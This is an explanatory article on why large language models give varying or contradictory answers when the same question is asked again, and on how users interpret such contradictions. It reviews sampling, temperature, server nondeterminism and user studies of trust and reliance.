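# What users infer when an AI model contradicts itself on a repeated question

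## Why answers vary and what a contradiction shows

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate a new answer each time someone asks a question instead of looking one up in a stored list. Asking the same model the same question again is called resampling. Variation is any difference between the answers, including differences in wording, length or detail, even if both answers can be true. Occasionally the answers contradict each other, meaning they cannot both be true.

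Most variation is harmless. Two recipes for lentil soup, for example, can differ without either being wrong. But when two answers contradict each other, at least one must be false, so the reader learns that the model can get the question wrong, which a single answer would not have shown. How people interpret the contradiction affects whether they check the answer, give up on the chatbot or keep the version they prefer. It is also relevant to choices companies make out of users' sight, such as how much randomness to allow and whether to show one answer or several.

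### Sampling and temperature

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random draw is called sampling. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why does the answer vary for the same question asked multiple times*, one reply compared the process to rolling a die. Ten rolls give one sequence, and ten more rolls of the same die give another.

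A single word sampled early can decide the whole answer. Suppose a model answering a yes/no question has a 70% chance of opening with "Yes" and a 30% chance of opening with "No". Roughly three users in ten will then read an answer that opens with "No". Each later token depends on the text before it, so the rest of the answer will usually be a fluent argument for whichever word came up. Users don't see the 70–30 split. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, but they sample that reasoning too, so the answers just diverge earlier, often in text the user cannot see.

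Temperature is the setting that controls how often a model picks tokens other than the most probable one. The model raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the 70–30 split stays as it is. At 0.5 it becomes about 84–16, at 2 it becomes about 60–40, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable token. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google use a default of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 2, and that most public chat interfaces run at the same value. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) notes that the public web pages of ChatGPT, Gemini and the search chatbot Perplexity don't let users change the temperature. A lower temperature makes a model repeat its most probable answer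 more often, whether or not that answer is right.

### Other causes of variation

Answers can vary even at a temperature of 0, which should make them repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines traced this variation to how busy the servers are. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on traffic, changes how the machine groups its additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks, and the text that follows then differs too. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted the finding that ordinary processors have the same problem as graphics chips, which people tend to blame. Several other groups,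 cited in *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), have also found answers changing on hosted services under settings that should have kept them the same.

The text a model receives is also usually longer than the question a user types. It can include the earlier conversation and any standing instructions in the user's account. A post on John D. Cook's blog, *An AI odyssey part 2 prompting peril* (2026), describes two colleagues who asked ChatGPT essentially the same question about whether a programmer could make an OpenAI model reason for longer. One was told no. The other was told yes and given the name of the interface to use. The post lists the wording, the account instructions and the conversation history as possible causes but cannot establish which one was responsible, and in most cases a user couldn't either.

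Answers also vary because chatbots often search the web before they answer, and search results change. But answers differ even when the search queries and cited sites are the same. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared pairs of ChatGPT answers that matched on both, using a scale where 1 means identical lists in identical order. Those pairs averaged only 0.82. Routing between different versions of a model, or experiments that a provider runs on its users, might account for some of the remaining variation, but the team could not separate these causes from outside.

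Providers also replace their models, sometimes without the user noticing. In *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023) tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard on 122 common misconceptions about computer security, five times each. They asked all their questions within two days in March 2023 to make an update in between unlikely, and for Bard they refreshed the chat and deleted the history after every question. Everyday users don't take these precautions, and to them a contradiction caused by an update looks the same as one caused by sampling. The sensible reaction differs, however, because after an update or a fresh search the later answer may be better informed.

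### How often answers flip

The figure that newspapers and managers are most likely to have seen comes from *Unstable Intelligence*, a Washington State University study (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 719 hypotheses from articles in nine marketing and management journals, asked ChatGPT ten times in identical words whether each was true or false, and scored its answers against the articles' findings. Accuracy rose from 76.5% with the free version of GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 to 80% with the free version of GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. Because blind guessing would score 50% on a true/false question, the team also reports a figure adjusted for chance, about 60%.

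The university's press release, *AI gets a D*, adds that ChatGPT "consistently estimated only 73% of the statements accurately". The exact figure, 72.9%, is the share of hypotheses that GPT-5 mini got right all ten times. It got another 13.9% wrong all ten times, so its answer never changed on 86.8% and flipped at least once on about 13%, not on the 27% that readers could easily infer from the release. In 2024 the share with at least one flip was about 20%. Cicek recalls in the release that "there were several cases where there were five true, five false", but even if every unstable hypothesis had split that evenly, two answers picked at random would have contradicted each other on only about 7% of the 719 hypotheses.

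These were small or old models answering hard questions, since the result of a marketing experiment is difficult for anyone to guess. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what people ask. It took 270 requests for advice from logs of real conversations and put each one ten times to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and two models with downloadable weights, all at default settings. It then compared all 45 pairs of answers to each request, using a small model that scores whether one passage follows from another. GPT-5.5 answered consistently on 97.0% of the requests, Gemini on 94.4% and Claude on 92.2%.

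Those percentages don't exactly measure how often answers contradicted each other. A request passed if its average score was above one half, so it could pass despite a few contradictory pairs, or fail because some answers were merely more specific than others. But some answers did contradict each other. Asked whether HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, makes a site safe, Claude said in one run that it guarantees encryption and a check on the site's domain. In another run, Claude insisted that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored 9 or more out of 10 for quality.

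Newer models still give inconsistent answers to hard problems, though the best of them may not. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one engineering set in each of three runs. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of them at least once but only 16 every time, so its results on eight problems varied between runs.

How much variation a study finds depends heavily on what it counts. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues sent three chatbots 200 questions that call for a list, such as requests for product recommendations, fifty times each for each of two countries, and collected 60,000 responses. Two answers to the same question named a different item first 32% of the time. These differences are seldom contradictions, because many board games can fairly top a list of good board games. By contrast, Dalla Pria and colleagues put 15 questions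 about bird flu to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash thirty times each and found average similarities of meaning between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those answers may still have contradicted each other, because the method measures similarity in overall meaning, and two long answers can be very similar overall while disagreeing on the one sentence that matters. Kim and colleagues checked 50 pairs by hand and chose their own scoring method over similarity measures for that reason.

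### Four outcomes for the user

Someone who sees a contradiction may conclude that the model is unreliable on this question (local detection) or on everything (general distrust). Or they may keep whichever answer fits what they already believed or wanted (cherry-picking). These reactions can mix. For example, a person might well say that chatbots are useless but still act on the answer they liked.

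That last possibility is why researchers separate trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which they usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the model's answer, and overreliance is doing so when the answer is wrong. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) warn that inconsistent behaviour will over time "likely lead to diminished trust". They predict a change in attitude but offer no measurement, and they don't say whether users would lose trust in the system for one kind of task or for all of them.

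A fourth outcome, in which the user never notices the contradiction, is probably more common than the others. A person who asks once sees only one answer. Kim and colleagues observe that a conversation with a chatbot is private and one-on-one, whereas on a public forum other readers can challenge a reply and refine it. The clash between two confident answers about OpenAI's interface came to light only because two colleagues on the same project happened to ask the same thing and then talked.

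### What a contradiction is worth

To judge whether users react well to a contradiction, we need to know what a well-informed person would conclude from it. For example, a model might answer two kinds of yes/no questions, solid and shaky. On the solid ones, which make up 80% of the total, it is right 98% of the time. On the shaky ones, which make up the other 20%, it is right half the time, no better than chance. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 88.4%. A tester then asks it 10,000 such questions twice each, in separate chats so that the first answer can't affect the second.

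| | Both answers right | Both answers wrong | Answers contradict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid questions | 7,683 | 3 | 314 | 8,000 |
| Shaky questions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| All questions | 8,183 | 503 | 1,314 | 10,000 |

The answers contradict each other on 1,314 questions, about 13%, and 1,000 of those questions are shaky. A contradiction is therefore strong evidence about that particular question, raising the chance that it is shaky from 20% to 76%. When the answers match, they are right 8,183 times out of 8,686, or about 94%. Matching answers therefore warrant somewhat more confidence than a single answer, and contradictory answers warrant much less.

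When a model gives two contradictory answers to a yes/no question, exactly one is right, and their order doesn't indicate which. The chance that each answer is right therefore drops from 88.4% to 50%. The 50% figure holds whatever the mix of solid and shaky questions.

The same reasoning shows what is wrong with cherry-picking, and it isn't quite the obvious thing. Say a user was 70% sure of "yes" before asking. If the model errs as readily in one direction as in the other, a yes and a no cancel out, and the user should still be 70% sure of "yes". Going with "yes" is then perfectly sensible. The error lies in feeling surer than before because the model "agreed", when the model has contributed nothing. (Some models do lean one way. On hypotheses that the research had not supported, GPT-5 mini gave the right answer only 16.4% of the time in the tests by Cicek and colleagues, because it called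 nearly everything true. A stray "false" from a model like that probably deserves more weight than a stray "true".)

There is some evidence that instability is concentrated in certain questions, though real questions surely fall along a range from solid to shaky. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on engineering problems that each had a sound version and a flawed one. In one family of problems, the model gave the same verdict both times on all 18 sound versions, but on only 11 of the 18 flawed ones. Its total for the flawed versions hardly changed, from 9 out of 18 to 8 out of 18, because the seven changed verdicts nearly cancelled out, so someone who looked only at the totals would have thought the model was stable.

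### When one contradiction should count against the rest

In the example, the person reading the answers already knows that the model is right 88.4% of the time overall and will contradict itself on about 13% of questions. They therefore expect some contradictions, and a contradiction on one question gives them no new information about an unrelated one. It would be a mistake to distrust the model in general because of it.

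Hardly any real user is in that position. Suppose a user knows only that a new chatbot is one of two kinds and thinks them equally likely. The better kind has the mix above. In the worse kind, 60% of questions are shaky, which lowers its accuracy to 69.2%. Before any test, the user should expect 78.8% of answers to be right. The worse kind contradicts itself on about 32% of questions and the better kind on 13%, so a single contradiction raises the chance of having the worse kind from 50% to 71%. Expected accuracy on the next, unrelated question then falls to 74.8%.

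Some general distrust is reasonable for a user who does not know the mix, but it should be mild. Trust should fall by four points on other questions, compared with nearly 29 on the question that produced the contradiction. Abandoning the system after one contradiction is an overreaction, unless the user was very unsure beforehand how bad it might be or the stakes are high enough that a small loss of accuracy matters.

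Counting contradictions across many questions works better than reacting to a single one. If the same user asks ten different questions twice each and finds one contradiction, the probability that the chatbot is the better kind rises to 78%. Four contradictions in ten would make it 89% likely to be the worse kind. The first result is slightly odd from the user's point of view, because they will remember the one contradiction and can easily forget the nine matching pairs that outweigh it.

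The limited evidence available suggests that shaky questions don't cluster much by subject, so a contradiction about one medicine probably shouldn't count against everything the model writes about medicines. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that differences between individual questions accounted for about two thirds of the differences in stability, while topic accounted for 3%. Objective questions were clearly more stable than subjective ones, but everything the team could code about a question, from its subject to its language, explained only about a fifth of the differences between questions. The team measured changes in lists, and contradictions might cluster more, but a user who guesses from the subject alone which of their other questions are shaky will probably guess badly.

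### When the model is wrong every time

The 94% figure for matching answers assumes, generously, that the model has a fair chance of being right on every question. Suppose instead that it gets 5% of questions wrong every time, perhaps because its training data repeated a common mistake, and that these questions come out of the solid group, leaving it with 75%. Resampling cannot expose these errors, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time, and each repetition makes the user more confident in it.

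Under the original assumptions, two matching answers are right 94% of the time and five are right 99% of the time. With the 5% of fixed errors, those figures fall to about 88% and 92%, and more repeats cannot raise the figure above 93%. The Washington State data look more like this second case, or worse. GPT-5 mini was right on 84% of the hypotheses for which it gave the same answer ten times in a row, four percentage points above its overall accuracy of 80%.

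Engineers have relied on agreement between samples for years. The simplest method, self-consistency, draws several answers from the model and returns the most common one. This raises accuracy, and Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counts it among the most widely used techniques of its kind. The degree of agreement has been less reliable as a measure of confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples, fifty per question, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. More agreement went with more correct answers in every comparison, but only weakly, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. Agreement was most misleading for GPT-4.1, the most self-consistent model. On the science questions, at least 80% of its samples agreed in about three quarters of cases, and the majority answer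 was wrong in 48% of those cases.

GPT-4.1 is an old model, but the problem also appears in models that reason. Althoubi tested open models from the Qwen3 family, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing anything else. Switching it on made wrong answers more alike. The chance that two wrong answers coincided rose in all ten comparisons, and on one set of competition problems it went from 14% to 26% in the smaller model. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled in the accuracy of a majority vote. Both changes mean that someone watching for contradictions will see fewer of them, and that a larger share of the remaining errors will come without any warning.

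Semantic entropy refines the same idea. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group a model's answers by meaning, so that two phrasings of one claim count as one, and then measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. A wide spread suggests that the model is making something up. The team says the method detects only confabulations, their term for the subset of errors that are arbitrary and so change from one sample to the next.

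Later work has shown that a large share of false answers can be consistent across samples. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that the share of false answers for which every sample had the same meaning ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous trivia questions to 99% on summaries of financial documents. Semantic entropy is exactly zero for all of these answers, which should indicate confidence. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors and count one only when fifteen random samples and the model's most probable answer all agree and are all wrong. In their tests, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew larger, but self-consistent errors did not. Semantic entropy separated variable errors from correct answers very well, but did about as well as guessing on self-consistent errors.

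Asking a different model can sometimes expose an error that the first model would repeat if asked again. Tan and colleagues found that a larger model from another company shared only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors. The overlap may be higher on harder questions or with newer systems. Ding found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, at least the smaller ones, chose the same wrong options more often than would be expected by chance.

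## Two or three conflicting answers side by side

A well-informed reader would take a contradiction as a strong warning about the AI's answer to that question and a weak warning about its answers to other questions. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) is probably the largest direct test so far of what ordinary readers do. The researchers showed 252 people one, two or three chatbot answers to the same question, then recorded what people thought of the AI and which answer they settled on.

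The answers came from GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and the team edited them by hand, so we can't use the study to estimate how often today's chatbots contradict themselves. It is more useful as evidence of how people react, because someone reading two confident paragraphs that name different countries is in much the same position whichever model wrote them.

### Five types of inconsistency

Before the experiment, the team looked at how ChatGPT's answers differ. They took 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. For each one they compared three pairs of answers. One pair came from asking the same question twice, one from rewording the question, and one from asking ChatGPT whether its answer was correct. Five of the researchers sorted the differences in these 60 pairs into five types:

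- Main answer inconsistency: the passages give different answers and support them with different details. ChatGPT once named China as the large country that spends the most on international tourism, and once the United States.
- Detail volume inconsistency: the answer is the same, but one passage makes more supporting points. For example, only one of two passages about raising a chimpanzee as a human child brought up the ethics of doing so.
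- Detail content inconsistency: the answer and the number of points are the same, but the points differ. One passage explained America's love of coffee by morning routines, and another by colonial history.
- Detail expansion inconsistency: the points are the same, but one passage says more about them. Both passages might mention that gluten-free products lack nutrients, while only one adds that they may contain extra sugar and fat.
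- Paraphrasing inconsistency: only the wording differs.

Only the first type always involves a contradiction, and the rest are mostly harmless variation. The team built the experiment around paraphrasing, the most common type, and main answer inconsistency, which they expected to affect readers most.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers asked every participant which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The right answer is the United Kingdom, which only about 20% of people in a pilot study knew or guessed. The researchers sent the question to ChatGPT repeatedly until they had one passage that named the United Kingdom and one that named Germany. They cut each to one paragraph of at most 180 words and rewrote the two so that both made the same supporting points, such as the importance of universities and research institutes, about different countries. ChatGPT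 then paraphrased each passage twice, which gave the researchers three right passages and three wrong ones. They corrected any paraphrase that had changed the content.

Each participant saw one, two or three of these passages, and the groups together covered every possible order of right and wrong. The team randomly assigned 18 people to each of the 14 groups (two groups saw one passage, four saw two and eight saw three). In all, 144 people saw a contradiction, of whom 36 saw one passage against one and 108 saw two against one.

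Each person first answered the question unaided and rated their confidence. They then read the passages, answered three questions about them without searching the web, and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale. The participants were native English speakers in the United States and Britain, and half finished in under seven minutes. Random assignment makes the comparisons between groups fair, but the results all come from a single factual question that each person answered once, with little at stake.

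### What readers thought of the AI

People who saw a contradiction rated the AI's capacity slightly lower (regression coefficient β = −0.16 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.23 to −0.09). The coefficient was −0.18 for readers of two passages and −0.13 for readers of three, which is too small a difference to show that either format lowered ratings more.

Most of those who commented on the conflict took it as a sign that the AI did not understand the information. One wrote, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer." Others still thought well of the AI because its reasoning seemed sound, even though it had led to two different countries. The rating can't show whether participants doubted the AI only on this question or distrusted it in general, because they rated the AI as a whole after seeing it answer only one question.

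Many of these judgements were based on a mistaken idea of why the answers differed. Some participants thought the AI had retrieved incorrect information. Others thought it had become confused after reading conflicting sources, or described it as programmed with a database. The answers actually differed because of random sampling. Participants who saw several passages had even received an explanation of why there was more than one.

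These beliefs could affect what people do next. Someone who pictures a database with a bad entry has no reason to expect a different answer from asking again and may assume that only that entry is wrong, while someone who pictures a confused mind might expect mistakes in other answers too. Lee and colleagues did not test either possibility. The retrieval explanation is also less wrong than it was in 2023, because chatbots now often search the web.

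### What the comprehension score measures

More surprisingly, the study found that contradictions seemed to improve comprehension. In the regression, people who saw conflicting passages scored higher (β = 0.13, interval 0.07 to 0.20). But the raw averages were similar whether or not the passages conflicted, so the finding depends on the statistical adjustment and on what the score counts.

The score is the percentage of the three questions that a person got right. The first question asked for the main answer, and only "United Kingdom" was marked correct, so someone who understood a passage about Germany and reported what it said got the question wrong. To that extent, the score measures whether people reached the true answer rather than whether they understood the text. The second question asked about a supporting point that each passage tied to its own country, so the choice of country probably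 affected that mark too. Only the third asked about a detail that was the same in every passage.

Contradictions were associated with higher scores on the first question (β = 0.24) and the second (β = 0.15), but had no significant effect on the third. If conflict simply made people read more closely, the improvement should have been easiest to see on the third question, because readers could answer it correctly without choosing a country.

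The regression adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of the contradiction from the effect of seeing both right and wrong information. It is meant to compare conflicting passages with matching ones while holding constant the share of passages that were right. But matching passages are either all right or all wrong, while conflicting ones are always a mixture, so there are no matching passages with the same share right to compare them with.

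The raw averages are the fairer comparison here. The design was balanced, so half of all the passages were right among people who saw agreement and also among people who saw conflict. On that comparison, contradictions neither helped nor harmed comprehension by much. (The same problem makes the exact size of the fall in perceived capacity uncertain, but that fall also appears in the raw averages.)

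Lee and colleagues found the gain in comprehension with two passages (β = 0.11) but no significant effect with three. They suggest that three passages were too much to read, so people skimmed. That is plausible, though they ran a separate regression for each format and did not directly test the difference between the two. A simpler explanation is that people with three passages could choose the answer that appeared most often.

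### Who changed their answer

The team also measured whether people acted on what the AI told them, which the ratings and scores don't show. They looked at participants whose first answer was right when the AI's was wrong, or the reverse, and counted how many adopted the AI's answer. When the passages split two to one, they treated the majority answer as the AI's.

| Passages shown | Person's first answer | Adopted the AI's answer |
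|---|---|---|
| One, two or three, all right | Wrong | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| One, two or three, all wrong | Right | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two right, one wrong | Wrong | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Two wrong, one right | Right | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When people saw a single passage or several that agreed, 54 out of 57 adopted the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. Of the 19 people who started with the right answer and saw only wrong passages, 18 gave up their answer.

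A dissenting passage reduced reliance considerably, and by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. When the passages split two to one, 38 of 54 people followed the majority. Of the 16 people who began with the right answer and saw a wrong majority, 11 switched to the wrong answer, even though one of the three passages supported their original answer.

Resistance of this kind can prevent corrections as well as mistakes. If people facing a split had followed the majority 95% of the time, about 15 of the 16 who began right would have been misled, and about 36 of the 38 who began wrong would have corrected themselves. Compared with those estimates, the dissenting passage led to about four fewer mistakes and about nine fewer corrections. The lost corrections outnumbered the avoided mistakes because few people knew the answer to begin with. The groups are small, so the study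 could easily have missed a moderate difference between right and wrong majorities.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger dataset. For *More Isn't Always Better*, they asked participants in Japan to make 50 predictions each, about a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. In one part of the study, 89 people received advice from three AIs. These were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. When the three AIs agreed with each other but not with the participant about income, the participant switched 84% of the time, compared with 44% when the AIs split two to one. The switching rate also fell by about half on reoffending, from 56% to 28%, and on dating, from 63% to 35%.

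Participants were less likely to adopt the majority's answer when the panel split, whether that answer was right or wrong. On income, participants who had started with the right answer kept it against a wrong majority 60% of the time when the panel split, compared with 21% when it was unanimous. Those who had started with the wrong answer switched to a right majority's answer 46% of the time after a split, compared with 90% after a unanimous verdict. Overall, people who had disagreed with the majority were no more accurate after a split than after a unanimous verdict, and on income they were slightly less accurate.

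### Counting votes

Participants in the Lee study most often dealt with three conflicting passages by majority vote. One was confident in Germany because it "came out twice out of the three passages". Majority voting could not help in this experiment, because the majority was wrong in exactly half of the split arrangements. Participants could not have known this, and outside the laboratory the majority answer is usually more likely to be correct.

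The majority answer is much less reliable than it feels, though. In the earlier example, the model is right 88.4% of the time. If someone asks it each of 10,000 yes/no questions three times, the answers split two to one on about 1,970 questions, and the majority is right on about 1,211 of those, or 61%. Most of the splits come from the shaky questions, where the majority is no better than a coin toss. A user who feels reassured by two matching answers out of three should be less confident than if they had asked only once.

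Votes are more informative when they come from separate models that make different mistakes. Tsuchiya and Baba used advisers like this, and advice from three rather than one improved accuracy on two of the three tasks, from about 71% to 74% on income and from 64% to 68% on dating. Five advisers did no better than three. When a panel of five split three to two, participants were no more accurate after the advice than before it. The result for three advisers is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that a third passage didn't help, because they showed paraphrases of just two passages, so a second vote for Germany added no new evidence.

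People seem to give weight to agreement between a model's answers even when it is uninformative. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced with help from GPT-5.1. The model gave one verdict from the photographs, one from the specifications and an overall verdict from both. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two partial verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. When people could see that the partial verdicts agreed, they followed correct advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) and overruled wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Their decisions hardly changed when they could see that the partial verdicts conflicted.

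That last result differs from Lee and colleagues' finding that conflict clearly reduced reliance. The most likely reason is that the car buyers also had an overall verdict, which they could follow without settling the conflict themselves. The partial verdicts also came from different evidence, so a conflict between them may have looked more natural than two paragraphs that answer the same factual question with different countries. In the Nobel experiment, 14 of the 15 people who saw a single passage that differed from their own answer adopted it, so agreement between passages could hardly have increased reliance.

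### Whether conflict made people think harder

Lee and colleagues conclude that contradictions can prompt people to examine the answers critically instead of simply following the AI. Several participants' comments support this conclusion. One wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information", and another reported thinking more about the text's content.

But stopping to think only helps if it leads to a better choice. When the team asked people how they had chosen between the passages, one person said they picked the passage that seemed more logical, another the more fluent one, and a third the one that matched what they already knew. Fluency could not show which passage was right, because the same model had written or paraphrased them all. Logic could hardly help either, since the researchers had given both sides the same supporting points. People also seem to have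 been influenced by the order of the passages, which would not sway a critical reader. They were less likely to end up with the right country if a wrong passage came first.

Relying on prior knowledge is more defensible, and it helped participants whose prior knowledge was right. But one participant who saw two conflicting answers reasoned that one of them agreeing with their own "may suggest it could be correct". This repeats the mistake of cherry-picking, because the other answer is equally strong evidence against theirs.

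The same habit can lead to mistakes even among people who know the subject well. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), experienced quiz players gave a team answer, saw the answers of two AI systems and then decided whether to change theirs. Teams switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, but 45% when the AIs disagreed, even if one of them was right. When a team's wrong answer matched one of the AIs' answers, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Across all questions, teams missed only 3.9% of their chances to be corrected.

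These players did learn to choose between conflicting answers, however. Over the tournament, the share of disagreements in which they picked the right AI rose from 27% to 75%. Unlike the Nobel participants, they had plenty of practice, could learn which systems to trust, and could check an explanation against the clues in the question. Users who see two answers resampled from one model can't compare track records, because both answers come from the same source.

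*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested people who saw a language model's arguments for each of two possible answers. They were more accurate than people without the arguments when the model's own guess was wrong, but there was no evidence that they were more accurate overall.

In the Nobel experiment, contradictions therefore seem to have made people less willing to follow the AI, but no better at judging when to follow it. That reluctance could still be valuable for someone who can look the answer up. The experiment did not let participants search, so it could not show whether contradictions lead people to check the answer, which would be the most useful effect.

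### One answer above 90% accuracy, two below

Lee and colleagues use their results to advise designers that one answer is enough if a model is more than 90% accurate, because errors are rare and a second answer might introduce one. If the model is less accurate, they recommend showing two answers, which they consider enough to discourage overreliance without overwhelming the reader.

The 90% figure is not derived from the data. The team resampled their 252 participants to simulate models that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. Two passages gave better comprehension scores than one at every level of accuracy, and the advantage grew as accuracy rose. In these simulations, two answers therefore helped comprehension most at the levels where the rule recommends showing one. Because a model that is right 98% of the time hardly ever contradicts itself, the growth must come mainly from people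 who read two correct passages, and there were only 18 of them.

Lee and colleagues also report no switching data for the format the rule recommends. A one-to-one split has no majority, so they did not calculate how many of those 36 readers followed the AI. The evidence that conflict reduces reliance comes entirely from people who saw three passages, the format the researchers advise against.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the rule shouldn't be based on accuracy. Someone who sees two answers and picks one at random will be right as often as someone who sees only one, whether the model is 60% accurate or 99%. A second answer improves decisions only if people choose better than chance or check the answers. Higher accuracy makes the extra reading less worthwhile, since there are fewer errors to catch, but the stakes matter as much. A second answer about a drug dose may be worth reading even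 if the model is right 97% of the time.

A second answer also does harm when it repeats a mistake, because the repetition looks like confirmation. In the 10,000-question example, the first answer is wrong 1,160 times. The second answer contradicts it in 657 of those cases, which warns the user, and repeats the error in the other 503. In the Nobel experiment, all seven people who began with the right answer and then saw two matching wrong passages gave up their own answer. The larger the share of a model's errors that it makes every time, the more often a second answer will seem to confirm an error instead of warning the user about it.

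An average accuracy figure also doesn't show which questions the model answers unreliably. The model in the example falls just below 90%, so under the rule it would show two answers to every question, including the 80% on which it is nearly always right. Another of Lee and colleagues' suggestions avoids this. A system could generate many answers, show the two most common and state what share of the answers supported each. The reader would then know whether the split was 95 to 5 or 50 to 50, which the two answers alone don't show.

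Letting people ask for a second answer might work better than showing one to everybody. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) gave participants the option of a second opinion on an AI's recommendation. Those who used it seemed to rely less on wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. If the same is true of resampled answers, a second answer would be most useful from a model that seldom contradicts itself. The 90% rule instead reserves second answers for less accurate models, which will usually contradict themselves more often.

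## Ten answers at once, and changes of style

Most variation between a chatbot's answers is milder than a contradiction such as "Germany" and "the United Kingdom". Two small studies tested a wider range of variation than Lee and colleagues did. The results suggest that people don't treat all variation as a sign of unreliability, and that some of it even improves their opinion of the model.

### One answer against ten

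Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all graduate students and most of them in computer science. The model was GPT-4, now long out of date, and the team set its temperature to 1 so that ten answers would visibly differ. Each participant received one of four questions and kept it for the whole session:

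- Who invented the lightbulb?
- Which of three people in a logic puzzle has an elder brother?
- Is Jupiter denser than Saturn, and why?
- What is the most effective way for a senior engineer to keep a healthy work-life balance?

Participants first answered the question themselves. They then saw a single answer from GPT-4, a set of ten, and another set of ten with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. The highlighting came from *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024) and was meant to make the answers easier to compare. Half saw the single answer first and half saw it last. The team told participants to imagine they had asked the same question on ten separate occasions, to simulate resampling. After each display, participants filled in questionnaires about workload, trust and how human the model seemed.

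None of the questionnaires showed a significant difference between one answer and ten, with or without highlighting. But a study of 19 people, even if everyone sees every display, will usually miss a difference smaller than about two thirds of a standard deviation. Lee and colleagues found a fall in ratings much smaller than that.

The main test also pooled all four questions. If ten conflicting answers to the logic puzzle lower trust and ten matching answers about Jupiter raise it, the average may hardly move even though many people have changed their minds. Swoopes and colleagues compared the question groups and found a few differences with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, but they call these leads "possibly faulty". Each group had only four or five people, and with so many comparisons some low p-values would turn up by chance.

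The trust questionnaire has another problem, which would affect any study of resampling that used it. Participants rate whether the system "responds the same way under the same conditions at different times". Someone who has just read ten conflicting answers should give a low rating because that is what they saw, while someone who has read one answer can only guess. A lower score on this item therefore wouldn't show that a person had become less willing to believe the model.

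### How people interpreted agreement and conflict

The interviews are more informative, because participants explained what they were reacting to. In the logic puzzle, Keira and Clarissa have brothers and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family and the other two are the youngest in theirs, so Clarissa is the one with an elder brother. In the example set of ten answers that the team published, eight began by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa, so a majority vote on the opening sentences would have chosen the wrong person. Two of the eight then contradicted themselves by giving Clarissa an elder brother.

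This kind of conflict lowered people's confidence. One participant was inclined to trust a single answer because they had nothing to compare it with, but took different answers to mean that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another said they would "absolutely not" know what to expect the next time they used the system.

Three of the five people who had the puzzle came to doubt the model's ability to reason logically. One of them said, "Its logic power is poor, but it's good at giving you information." This doubt is broader than local detection but narrower than general distrust, because it applies to one kind of task. The participant was also drawing on earlier experience with chatbots, so we can't attribute the judgement entirely to the ten answers.

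Judging a model by the kind of task may be more sensible than judging it by subject, which turned out to be a poor guide to stability. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times. Answers to factual questions, such as the paper's publication reference, had an average similarity of 0.92, while answers that had to justify something averaged 0.55. These scores support the idea only loosely, though, because a justification can be worded in more ways than a reference.

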